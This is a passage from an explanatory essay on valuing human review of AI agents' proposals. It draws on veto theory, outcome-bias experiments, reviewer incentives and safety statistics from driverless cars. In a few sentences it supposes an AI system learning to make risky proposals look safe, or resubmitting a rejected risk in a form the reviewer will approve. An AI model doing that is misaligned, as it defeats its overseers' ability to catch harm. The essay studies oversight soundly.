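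Her value also depends on how many proposals she has to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the share of an AI agent's actions that should go ahead without review. If a review costs c, one unreviewed action has an expected harm of h, and β measures how strongly errors spread between unreviewed actions, the best share is

a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

provided this lies between 0 and 1. If h is 0.3 of c and β is 1.5, about 78% of actions should go unreviewed. If h is greater than c, a person should review everything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that the particular numbers matter less than the general result, which is that the right amount of review depends on the ratio of harm to review cost and on how fast errors spread.

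The formula treats each review as equally effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) disputes that assumption by comparing two automated guards that send risky actions to a human. One sends five actions a day and the other five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second guard's reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", so she may miss the malicious action that the first guard's reviewer would catch. Suppose a filter sends only 100 of the 1,000 proposals for review, including all ten risky ones, and a fresher reviewer rejects nine of the risky proposals and two safe ones. Her role is now worth 9 × 8,020 − 2 × 2,000 = $68,180, over four times as much as before, though she may be the same person.

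Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also calculate the value of a veto before anyone uses it, but with the robot's probabilities. If the human knows what the action is worth and decides rationally, waiting for her decision never makes things worse on average, just as free information never hurts a rational decision-maker. The gain from waiting grows as the robot becomes less certain about what she wants, but it can be negative if she makes mistakes. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

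In this model, a robot that is certain its action is good assigns no value to waiting for review, even by a perfect reviewer. This remains true when the robot is wrong, which is when the reviewer's veto would be most valuable. So a company should not leave the AI system to estimate the value of human oversight.

### A veto that nobody uses

A reviewer who rightly approves every proposal has an expected difference of zero on every decision. Her power to reject may still have been valuable, partly because she might have received worse proposals. If each proposal has a 1% chance of being like the standard example, about 37% of batches of 100 will contain none. Having the reviewer above on duty for such a batch was still worth about $1,600 beforehand, just as fire insurance has value in a year without a fire.

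The power to reject can also change what people propose. The Kansas City radio station KCUR (2013) reported that George W. Bush was the first president since John Quincy Adams to go a whole term without vetoing anything. But Sarah Binder of the Brookings Institution told the station that Congress has a reason to respond to the veto even when the president doesn't use it, as long as Congress prefers something to nothing. Cameron likewise distinguishes the veto power from actual vetoes. In the standard theory, Congress changes its bills to avoid a veto, and vetoes happen mainly when it misjudges what the president will accept.

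An AI system could adapt in a similar way if its developers trained it to avoid rejections. Suppose it would make the ten risky proposals if there were no reviewer, but replaces them with harmless proposals that gain and lose nothing when there is one. The reviewer rightly approves all 1,000 proposals, and her presence is worth 10 × $8,020 = $80,200.

A clean record is not evidence that this has happened, however, because the system might never have made a risky proposal anyway, or it might have learned to make risky proposals look safe. Bush's record is open to other explanations too. Cameron thinks the attacks of September 11, 2001 made Democrats in Congress unusually deferential to Bush. Cameron also points out that political scientists cannot directly measure the veto power's effect, because every American president has had it. A company can measure a reviewer's effect more directly by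 running the same AI system in a test environment with and without a reviewer and comparing what the system tries to do.

### Changing the baseline

All these figures also depend on what would happen without the reviewer. A reviewer who could foresee every loss would be worth $10,000 per standard proposal if the company would otherwise carry them all out, but only $1,980 if it would otherwise drop them all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare waiting for the human with the *better* of acting and switching off. Here the better alternative is to drop every proposal, which averages $0, so the reviewer is worth $1,980 by their baseline.

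If the alternative is a typical reviewer who rejects 90% of these proposals, a rejection is worth $802. This baseline helps a company decide whom to hire, but not whether it needs reviewers at all, because typical reviewers score zero on average by definition, even if together they prevent enormous losses.

A backup can change the sign of a rejection's expected value. With the bank's fraud check, which stops 90% of losses, rejecting was worth −$980 instead of +$8,020. The −$980 assumes that losses the check stops cost nothing. If each one costs K to investigate and repair, a rejection also saves 0.009 × K on average, so it has positive expected value once K exceeds about $109,000. The 90% rate must also hold for payments like this one. If the check stops only 70% of losses from such payments, rejecting is worth 0.003 × 1,000,000 − 0.99 × 2,000 = +$1,020.

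The original $8,020 is still useful to a manager considering removing the check, because the reviewer's rejection would be worth that much if it were the only safeguard.

The subtraction also depends on what follows a rejection, which the standard example assumes is nothing. After a veto, Congress can revise the bill and pass it again, though Cameron finds that this is common only for the most consequential legislation. According to adambrown.info's *Cameron*, a summary of his book on veto bargaining, Congress made some concession in 80% of the bills it passed again. A rejection is worth 1,500 + 8,020 = $9,520 if the AI system responds with a safe version that earns $1,500, but nothing if it responds with the same risk in a form that the reviewer will approve.

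| What happens without the reviewer's rejection | What happens after it | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal goes ahead | Nothing | +$8,020 |
| The company bans such proposals | Nothing | $0 |
| A typical reviewer decides | Nothing | +$802 |
| The proposal goes ahead with a 90% reliable backup | Nothing | −$980 |
| The proposal goes ahead | A safe version earns $1,500 | +$9,520 |
| The proposal goes ahead | She approves the same risk in another form | $0 |

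The prospect of a revision can even justify rejecting a good proposal. Cameron notes that a president may veto an acceptable bill in the hope of a better one, at the risk that Congress then passes nothing. A reviewer who turns down a safe $2,000 in the hope of a safe $2,500 needs to be more than 80% sure that the better offer will come.

A rejection can also leave an existing danger in place. In 2008 President Bush vetoed a bill that would have banned waterboarding by government agencies, so the practice remained available to them. Suppose the standard proposal is a software update that also closes a security hole, and leaving the hole open has a 2% chance of costing $1,000,000. Rejecting the update now averages −$20,000 and approving it still averages −$8,020, so the rejection has an expected difference of −$11,980. The reviewer should approve the update, although approving it is exactly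 as risky as before.

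## How do people judge reviewers in practice, and what does each measure encourage?

When Sonia's board judges her, it already knows that her approval led to a $1,000,000 loss. It could ignore the loss and ask only whether she decided well on the evidence she had. Experiments suggest that people rarely manage this, and a reviewer who expects to be judged by the outcome may start to decide differently.

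### Rating the same decision with different endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five experiments in which students judged other people's decisions. In the first, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides that a man with chest pain should have a bypass operation, which would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70 but kills 8% of patients. The decision's average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it failed. Across the matched cases, success raised ratings by 0.70. The experiment may understate the effect, because each student rated both versions and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

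Baron and Hershey told the students the odds, so they could not reasonably take a death as a sign that the physician had ignored a high risk. In another experiment, they also explained that someone else performed the operation, so the result could not reflect the physician's surgical skill. Even the 25 students who said that results should not affect their predictions of a physician's future competence predicted greater competence, on average, when the physician's decision had turned out well.

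The last experiment used playing cards. A student picks a deck twice on behalf of herself and a partner, and each red card wins both of them $20. One deck is half red, and nobody knows the mix in the other, the "mystery" deck. She tries the mystery deck first and then switches. Switching makes sense if she drew a black card, but not if she drew a red one, because a red card is evidence that the mystery deck is mostly red. So the students who lost had decided better than those who won. Yet 13 of 29 raters became more willing to let a winner choose for them again, and 12 of 29 became less willing to let a loser do so.

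*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 online participants and preregistered predictions. Each participant saw only one version. The physician's decision received an average rating of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision himself, the gap was 0.77. The gaps in the original study were 0.53 and 0.21 respectively, but the designs differ, so the comparison is rough. Participants also had to state correctly whether the operation had succeeded before rating the decision, which may have drawn their attention to the result.

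The original study and the replication found different views on whether outcomes *should* count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their first 20 students, and seven said no. In the replication, average answers were above 4 on a scale where 5 meant that outcomes should definitely count. Only 44 people said outcomes should not count, and even they rated successes 0.64 standard deviations higher than failures. Participants answered just after giving their rating, so some may have been defending it. But if most managers sincerely believe that results should count, warning them about outcome bias may not change much.

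*Hindsight bias* is a different error, in which knowing the result changes people's estimate of how likely it was. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 demonstration by Baruch Fischhoff, in which people who knew how a story ended gave that ending a higher probability than people who did not, even when he asked them to estimate what someone without the knowledge would say. Suppose Sonia had sound evidence that the chance of the loss was 1 in 10,000, so that approving was worth about $1,900. If the board later remembers the risk as 1 in 100, her good decision will look like an $8,020 mistake. Writing down the estimate before she decides would prevent this. It would not prevent outcome bias, which the students who rated the bypass decision showed even though they were given the 8% figure.

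Baron and Hershey's experiment with gambles is closer to a reviewer's rejection than these medical cases are, because it involves an option that someone turned down. Forty students rated a man's choice to take a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the choice averaged 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid the $300. Over all the gambles, the prize he gave up affected ratings about half as much as the prize he received. If engineers replay Ruth's and Sonia's rejected proposals, Ruth will probably look worse than Sonia for the same decision. Without a replay they will look alike, and nobody will credit Sonia with saving the million.

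### Credit for prevention

Voters seem to give little credit for prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares American counties' votes in five presidential elections with federal spending on natural disasters. Raising relief payments in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, had no detectable effect on votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar prevented over $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

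Voters may fail to reward preparedness partly because they can't see the damage it prevents, an explanation Healy and Malhotra consider. Visibility can't be the whole story, because voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and not relief that helped a whole area, such as clearing debris, which anyone could see. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so we can't tell from the data whether voters would reward prevention that paid them personally. Something similar may happen in a company, where a customer will thank the employee who recovers $50,000 after a fraud but has no reason to thank anyone if the money never left the account.

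People can also give a precaution too much credit. In *Prospective Outcome Bias*, Lewis and Simmons asked about 400 people to imagine a raffle with 100 tickets and a $200 prize. Some held 60 tickets and others held 30, and all bought ten more for $10. The purchase was equally good for everyone, because it added ten percentage points to the chance of winning. It also made no difference to the result, because those with 60 tickets would have won anyway and those with 30 still lost. Even so, people rated the purchase higher if they had won. Similarly, a company that pays for reviewing and has a quiet year may feel that the money was well spent, even if the year would have been just as quiet without it. The raffle players knew they had bought tickets, whereas many voters probably don't know what their county spent on flood protection. This may partly explain why the players gave too much credit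 and the voters too little.

Lewis and Simmons find that this bias affects decisions in advance. People pay more to raise their chance of success from 80% to 90% than from 10% to 20%, because they expect to feel better about a cost that success follows. They model this as

willingness to pay = (1 − w) × improvement in expected value + w × final expected value

where w is the weight on how things are likely to end. For a $10 prize and a w of 0.2, people would pay $2.60 to go from 80% to 90% but only $1.20 to go from 10% to 20%, although each step is worth $1. A reviewer who thinks like this will take more trouble over an AI system that is already fairly safe than over a dangerous one.

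Near misses may mislead reviewers too. If a reviewer approves a harmful bank transfer and the bank's fraud check stops it, the company loses nothing, and she may conclude that approving such transfers is fine. Lewis and Simmons cite research in which outcome bias affected people's later decisions about evacuating before a hurricane.

### Blame for disagreeing with an AI

Most research on how people judge someone who overrules an AI comes from medicine. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked American adults, German adults and German physicians to judge an imaginary doctor whose chemotherapy had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor had followed or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful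 doctors could have made the same decision.

Among the 1,202 Americans, doctors who rejected the AI's advice scored 0.42 points lower than doctors who followed it, even when the treatment and the harm were the same. A doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if it had recommended the nonstandard dose. For a doctor who gave the nonstandard dose, the scores were 5.16 with the AI's support and 4.74 without it. The German results were less consistent. German adults clearly penalised disagreement only when the doctor gave the standard dose, and German physicians only when the doctor gave the nonstandard one.

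Other studies asked people to judge a radiologist who missed an abnormality on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants considered the radiologist more culpable if an AI had detected the abnormality. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* adds that mock jurors were more lenient if they knew the AI's error rates. That is encouraging, because judging the decision fairly requires that kind of information.

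An AI adviser may shield people from blame slightly less than a human adviser does. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people judged decision makers who had followed advice to act selfishly. They shifted slightly more responsibility onto human advisers than onto AI advisers (average scores of 37.8 and 35.7), but they did not punish decision makers any less for following a human.

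All the malpractice cases began with harm, so they do not measure outcome bias, but they do suggest how fear of blame might influence a reviewer. Suppose a hospital's AI system proposes a treatment, the reviewer rejects it, and the patient gets worse. Everyone can see the harm, and the AI's advice is on record against her. If she had approved the treatment and it had caused the harm, she could have pointed to the advice in her defense. Fear of blame may therefore lead a hospital reviewer to approve too much. A reviewer of payments may instead reject too much, because the million-dollar loss from a bad approval is obvious and a forgone $2,000 is not.

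### What paying for results encourages

Suppose a company pays a reviewer 1% of what her approved proposals earn, which is $20 for a proposal that gains $2,000, and charges her a penalty F if one of them loses the million. When the chance of the loss is p, approving is worth

20 × (1 − p) − F × p

to her on average, and rejecting is worth nothing. If she cares only about her average pay, she will approve whenever p is below 20/(20 + F).

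| Her penalty if the million is lost | Bonus for a gain | Highest risk she will approve |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $20 | 3.8% |
| $10,000 | $20 | 0.2% |
| $100,000 | $20 | 0.02% |
| Any amount | None | 0% |

The company should approve proposals with a risk of up to 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. A $10,000 penalty gives the reviewer the same limit, because she then bears 1% of the losses and receives 1% of the gains. She doesn't need credit for the disasters she prevents, since avoiding the penalty is reason enough to reject proposals above it.

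But few employees could pay $10,000 for one mistake. If the most the company can take from her is $500, she will approve the standard proposal, with its 1% risk. She expects to make 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 500 = $14.80 from it, while the company expects to lose $8,020. In 99 cases out of 100, the approval will look like a success.

A disaster can instead make reviewers too cautious. Suppose the company starts to dismiss anyone whose approval causes a loss, and losing her job would cost a reviewer $100,000. She will now reject a proposal worth $998 to the company because it carries a 0.1% risk. If the company also stops paying for gains, she has no reason to approve anything that carries any risk. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters may have overreacted in a similar way after the attacks of September 11, 2001, by encouraging excessive attention to airline security.

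### What paying for expectations encourages

A company could instead pay the reviewer 1% of the expected difference that each decision makes. Rejecting the standard proposal would earn $80.20, whether or not the proposal would have caused the loss. The reviewer would then be paid for good rejections and would not lose money through bad luck.

But someone has to supply the probabilities. If the reviewer does, each percentage point she adds to her risk estimate adds $10,020 to the expected difference and $100.20 to her pay. Vera sincerely believed that every proposal had a 5% chance of disaster, but this scheme would give a reviewer without her fears a reason to claim the same. That reviewer would also have a reason to reject harmless proposals, since any rejection earns a bonus if she claims a risk above 0.2%.

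The company could try to punish exaggeration by checking her estimates. Suppose engineers can replay every rejected proposal, and the company deducts

K × (q − x)²

from her pay, where q is the risk she stated and x is 1 if the replay ends in the loss and 0 if it doesn't. This is a *quadratic scoring rule*, and without the bonus it would make honesty her best policy. With the bonus, overstating the risk by an amount d earns her $10,020 × d and adds K × d² to the average deduction. She does best by exaggerating by d = 10,020/(2K). To limit the exaggeration to one percentage point, K has to be $501,000. An honest reviewer would then lose about $5,000 on average for each rejection of the standard proposal. If the replay showed that she had prevented the loss, the company would deduct nearly $500,000.

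It is more practical to take the probabilities from someone whose pay does not depend on them. This only reduces the problem, because the reviewer can still influence that person by writing an alarming report.

### When luck belongs in a reward

In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström studied how to pay people whose effort their employer can't see. The rule now known as the *informativeness principle* is that an employer should use a fact in setting pay if, given everything else it knows, the fact is evidence of what the employee did, even if it also depends partly on luck. A fact is useless only if it would have been just as likely whether or not the employee took care.

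Suppose a careful reviewer reads the system's logs and catches 90% of harmful proposals, while a careless one approves everything. If 1% of proposals are harmful, the chance of a loss on any one proposal is 0.1% with the careful reviewer and 1% with the careless one. The company can't tell which kind of reviewer it has, but it knows that 20% are careless. After a loss, the probability that she is careless rises to

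0.2 × 0.01 / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.001) = 71%

so the loss should affect her reward, even though 29% of the reviewers it happens to were careful. If one proposal passes without a loss, the probability falls only from 20% to about 19.9%.

If the company's computers record whether she read each log, and care involves only reading the logs, a loss adds no evidence about her. Under the principle, the company should then ignore it. The same is true of Ruth's and Sonia's approvals, because the company knows they had the same evidence and made the same decision. For the same reason, the size of a loss should not matter if it depends only on chance. If a supplier's failure ruined proposals that every reviewer approved that week, the loss is much weaker evidence against any one of them.

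The principle can also justify rewarding a reviewer when a replay shows that a proposal she rejected would have caused harm. In the earlier example of a log with some false warnings, 10% of the proposals with warnings were harmful, compared with 1% of all proposals. A replay is therefore ten times as likely to reveal harm if she rejected the proposal because of a warning as if she rejected it without reading the log. A company that can't see who reads the logs could sensibly pay a bonus when a replay reveals harm, although nine out of ten well-founded rejections would not earn it.

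Holmström's result shows that such facts have some value, but they may not be worth collecting. To use them, a company would have to know roughly how often careful and careless reviewers suffer losses. The result also concerns incentives, so it does not imply that an unlucky reviewer deserves blame. But it does distinguish a sensible use of outcomes from outcome bias. The students who read about the bypass operation already knew everything the physician knew, so under Holmström's principle the patient's death would have carried no weight.

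### Explaining the decision

A company can also ask reviewers to justify how they decided. Psychologists call this *process accountability*, and contrast it with *outcome accountability*, in which people answer only for results. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, found that people judged better when they expected to explain their method. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of such research, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that having to explain oneself encourages careful thought only under certain conditions, such as when people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, and don't know which answer their audience prefers. A reviewer who knows that her manager wants more rejections may look for reasons to reject.

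Jurors seem to care about process as well as results. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a mock trial with nearly 300 jurors, in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible damage. Some jurors were told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after an AI flagged it as abnormal, and others that the radiologist had read it twice. Jurors sided with the patient more often when there was a single reading, although the harm was the same. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, told AJMC (2026) that a second reading takes more time but should reduce legal liability when the radiologist misses something.

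This gives radiologists a reason to read scans twice whether or not the second reading finds more bleeds. A company that judges reviewers by their process creates the same temptation, because a reviewer can open every log without reading it and write a convincing reason for a decision she made by reflex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, repeats a recommendation that doctors record why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice, with a reason other than that the AI gave it. These records show where doctors and AI systems disagree, but they are less useful for judging a doctor who writes them mainly to protect herself.

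### The case for judging by results

Results are harder to manipulate than explanations or estimates. If a proposal loses the company a million, the loss appears in its accounts however well the reviewer argued for approval. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be a good basis for judging decisions when the decision maker knows much more than the judge, especially if the decision maker has a motive to deceive. A reviewer who has studied an AI system for years, and whose job depends on looking competent, may fit that description.

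Results can also show that everyone misjudged a risk. In Baron and Hershey's example, someone who knows that a deck of cards is half red learns nothing about the mix by drawing a card, but someone who doesn't know the mix learns a little from each draw. A company that treats its guess about a new AI system as known will ignore the evidence that could correct it.

Suppose the company believes that a type of proposal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the million, when the true chance is 1 in 100. Its reviewers approve 100 of them. By the company's figures, each approval is worth about $1,900, and a reviewer who rejects one has made a mistake. No amount of care in calculating expected differences will reveal the problem, because every calculation starts from the same wrong number. But there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 approvals ends in a loss, compared with 1% if the company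 were right. A single loss would therefore be strong evidence against its estimate. (How many decisions it takes to learn something about a particular reviewer is a separate matter.)

The correction works well in only one direction. If the company believes the risk is 1 in 100 when it is 1 in 10,000, its reviewers will reject every proposal of this type, and each rejection will cost about $1,900. They will never have a loss, and they won't find out that the proposals were safe unless someone replays the rejected ones or lets a few go ahead.

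## How many decisions does it take for results to show that a reviewer prevents harm?

Suppose a company's engineers replay every proposal that its reviewer rejects, and each replay correctly shows what would have happened. The company then knows the realized difference of every rejection. For the standard proposal, the average of these differences approaches $8,020, but slowly, because 99 rejections in 100 lose $2,000 each and the other one saves $1,000,000.

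The *standard deviation* measures how far individual results typically lie from their average. Here the two possible results are $1,002,000 apart, so it is

1,002,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $99,700

or about 12 times the expected difference. The average of n rejections is less uncertain than a single one, with a typical error (the *standard error*) of 99,700/√n. A common rule of thumb treats an average as evidence of a real effect once it is two standard errors from zero. An average of $8,020 gets there when

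n = (2 × 99,700 / 8,020)² ≈ 620.

A reviewer who rejects seven such proposals a year would need almost 90 years. Even then, she would fail the test about half the time because her actual average would be below $8,020. She would need about 1,200 rejections to have an 80% chance of passing.

Passing the test would show that rejecting these proposals saves money on average, but not that Sonia chooses well. Tom, who decides by coin toss, would be just as likely to pass after 620 rejections. To show that Sonia, who rejects every standard proposal, does better than a typical reviewer, who rejects 90% of them, the company has to detect a difference of $802 per proposal. This takes about 6,200 proposals if both judge the same ones, but about 117,000 each if they judge different ones, because luck in which proposals turn out to be harmful then adds much more noise.

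### Rarer losses need longer records

Now suppose the loss is $100,000,000 instead of $1,000,000, but its chance is only 1 in 10,000. Rejecting the proposal is still worth about $8,000 on average, but the standard deviation is ten times as large, so the number of rejections needed is a hundred times as large.

| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | Expected difference | Standard deviation | Rejections needed |
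|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $100,000 | $8,200 | $30,600 | 56 |
| 1 in 100 | $1,000,000 | $8,020 | $99,700 | 620 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000,000 | $8,002 | $316,000 | 6,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100,000,000 | $8,000 | $1,000,000 | 62,500 |

To see why, write p for the chance of the loss, L for its size and H for the expected harm, p × L. When p is small, the square of the standard deviation is close to p × L². Since L = H/p, this equals H²/p. If D is the expected difference, the number of rejections needed is therefore about

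n ≈ 4 × H² / (p × D²).

In the table, H is always $10,000 and D is always about $8,000, so n is about 6.25/p. If the loss is ten times rarer but the expected harm is the same, the record has to be about ten times longer. Whatever the value of p, the rejected proposals have to include about six harmful ones.

Shorter records can be misleading. There is a 37% chance that 100 rejections include no harmful proposal, in which case every replay shows the same $2,000 loss. The measured standard deviation is then zero, so an analyst using the usual formula would be completely confident that the reviewer was wasting money.

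### Counting incidents

Most companies can't replay rejected proposals, so they might count incidents instead. If incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate of λ a year, the number in any one year follows the *Poisson distribution*:

P(k incidents) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

Suppose a company expects one incident a year without review. A reviewer who prevents nothing still has a 37% chance (e^(−1)) of a first year without incidents. A reviewer who prevents half of all incidents has a 61% chance (e^(−0.5)). If a manager thought beforehand that the new reviewer was equally likely to be either, a year without incidents should raise the probability that she prevents incidents from 50% to only 62%.

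Bad luck can also make a good reviewer look ineffective. Even if she halves the rate, there is an 18% chance that her first year has more incidents than the year before she came.

To detect a halving reliably, the company could compare T years with review and T years without. The expected difference in the number of incidents is 0.5 × T. A Poisson count has a variance (the standard deviation squared) equal to its average, and the variances of the two counts add up to 1.5 × T. The convention is to accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there, which requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of detecting a real halving, called 80% *power*, the expected difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that. So

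T = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.5 / 0.5² ≈ 47

and the company needs 47 years with review and 47 without.

The time needed depends on how often incidents happen. A business with one incident a week could do the comparison in 47 weeks with review and 47 without. A bigger effect takes less time to detect. If the reviewer prevented 90% of incidents, a business with one incident a year would need about 11 years with review and 11 without, although this approximation is rough when the counts are so small.

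Older records help only up to a point. Even if the company knew the rate without review exactly, it would still need about 26 years with the reviewer. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, uses a school exam to explain why. If 300 of 1,000 pupils in a district fail, a class in which 10 of 20 fail is not statistically different from the rest. Comparing the class with 100,000 pupils across the state barely changes the uncertainty, because almost all of it comes from the class having only 20 pupils.

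Review can also change which incidents people notice. Suppose people used to report only half of all incidents, and a reviewer now prevents half of all incidents and makes sure that people report the rest. The recorded number stays the same, so she appears to have prevented none.

### A record with no incidents at all

When nothing has gone wrong, a simple calculation gives an upper limit on the risk. If each approval has a chance p of causing a loss, the probability of n approvals without one is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. So after n approvals without a loss, one can say with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than

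3 / n

which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

After 100 approvals without a loss, the upper limit on the risk of a loss is 3%. At that risk, approving the standard proposal would lose $28,060 on average. Approving makes money on average only when the risk is below 1 in 501, and showing that takes about 1,500 approvals without a loss. The limit applies to proposals like those the reviewer approved, so it doesn't measure the harm her rejections prevented.

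The rule also works for time. Three years without a harmful incident show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one a year. If the company knows it had one a year before, those three years are good evidence of improvement. But a reviewer who halves the rate has only a 22% chance of going three years without an incident, so this short test will mostly pass reviewers who stop nearly everything.

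A clean record is also weak evidence about the future. Someone who initially considers all incident rates equally plausible, and then sees ten years without an incident, should put the chance of another ten clean years at only one half. The chance is the same for a clean period of any length followed by another of equal length. Someone with other good reasons to think the rate is low can be more confident, but the extra confidence comes from those reasons.

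### Outcomes that nobody sees

Without replays, a company sees how approved proposals turn out but not rejected ones. Judges face the same problem in bail decisions, because they can't learn whether a defendant they kept in jail before trial would have fled. This is known as the *selective labels problem*. As D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data for evaluating a new way of deciding come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

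The gap is a particular problem for a reviewer because the company sees outcomes only from the proposals she approves, and her approvals make no difference under the standard baseline. Those outcomes show which harmful proposals she missed, but not which ones she caught.

Judging her by her approvals alone rewards her for rejecting too much. In the earlier case of 1,000 proposals, a warning marks 100 of them, including all ten that would lose the million. Suppose one reviewer rejects the marked proposals and approves the other 900, while another approves only 50 of the unmarked ones. Neither approves a harmful proposal, so both have perfect records, but the first earns the company $1,800,000 and the second only $100,000.

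Judging rejections by the outcomes of approvals can also make good rejections look worthless. Suppose a reviewer receives 10,000 standard proposals, of which 100 are harmful. The system's log has warnings for all 100 harmful proposals and for 900 harmless ones. She rejects the 1,000 proposals with warnings and approves the other 9,000, none of which causes a loss. An analyst who doesn't know about the warnings assumes the rejected proposals were like the approved ones. He concludes that all 1,000 were harmless and that rejecting them cost the company $2 million, but her rejections actually saved it $98.2 million.

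The analyst's method works well for Tom because he decides by tossing a coin. The proposals he approves are a random sample, so about 1% of them lose the million, and about 1% of those he rejects would have too. The method fails for a good reviewer because her skill makes the proposals she rejects different from those she approves.

If the company recorded the warnings, the analyst could limit the comparison to proposals with the same warning. But the careful reviewer never approved a proposal with a warning, so the analyst would have no approved proposals to compare with the ones she rejected. She may also know things that aren't in the data. For example, she may approve one payment but reject another that looks identical in the data because of what she learned by phoning the supplier.

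### When one loss outweighs the rest

The calculations with replays assumed that every harmful proposal causes the same loss. Real losses can differ enormously. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, very large losses are rare but still have a big effect on the average.

Suppose, for illustration, that every loss is at least $10,000 and that the chance of it exceeding x dollars is

(10,000 / x)^1.2

for any larger x. The average loss is then $60,000. Only one loss in 250 exceeds $1,000,000, but those losses account for 40% of the average. A company that has recorded 100 losses has a 67% chance of never having seen one of them. If it hasn't, its recorded average will typically be about $36,000, and it will undervalue every rejection that prevents a loss.

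The standard deviation of these losses is infinite, so the formula for the number of rejections gives no finite answer. The recorded average still approaches $60,000, but very slowly. Halving the typical error takes about 64 times as many observations, compared with four times as many for ordinary data.

Counting incidents avoids the infinite standard deviation, but it treats a $10,000 loss and a $10 million loss as equal. A reviewer who stopped every loss below $1 million and none above it would prevent 99.6% of the incidents but only 60% of the expected harm. A reviewer who stopped only the losses above $1 million would prevent 40% of the expected harm but only 0.4% of the incidents.

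### Systems that change before the data arrive

A record of 47 years is useful only if the same kind of reviewer checks the same kind of system throughout. If the company replaces its AI model every six months and expects one incident a year, each model produces half an incident on average. The reviewer changes too, as she gains experience or gets bored.

The obvious solution is to combine the records of successive versions. Most of Waymo's safety statistics do this, covering all the miles its cars have driven without a human driver. Waymo explains that dividing the miles more finely would reduce statistical power, and that studies of automatic braking often combine data from several manufacturers for the same reason. Recent versions carry more weight because the fleet is growing quickly. Of the 271 million miles driven up to June 2026, about 51 million came from the last three months.

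Combining software versions gives a fair picture of the fleet's past safety, but it may hide that a newer version is less safe. Waymo's cars have been in about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries in those 271 million miles. If a new version were ten times as dangerous, it would still average only about half of one such crash in its first 5 million miles. Waymo relies on a separate safety review before it releases new software, so it does not have to wait for crashes to learn whether a version is more dangerous.

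An AI system under review may change more than this between versions. A new model might have permission to make payments when the old one could only draft them. The company could then learn very little about the risk of the payments from a long record of harmless drafts.

### Software that must almost never fail

Safety engineers ran into these limits long before anyone reviewed AI proposals. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini recall that they wrote their well-known paper on the subject because some safety-critical systems were required to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies side by side would still take 342 years.

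Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) warned that the requirements for critical software are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level, while stating that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

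A company rarely needs that much certainty about a reviewer. Its problem is closer to the problem with driverless cars, where deaths are rare per mile but happen regularly across all road traffic.

### Driverless cars

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, or about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that.

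Showing that the cars are *better* takes much longer. If the human death rate is known, detecting a halving of it with 80% power requires about 2.4 billion miles, a distance over which human drivers would cause about 26 deaths. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that the cars would need "millions, if not billions, of miles" and that developers would have to find other ways of testing them. Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time.

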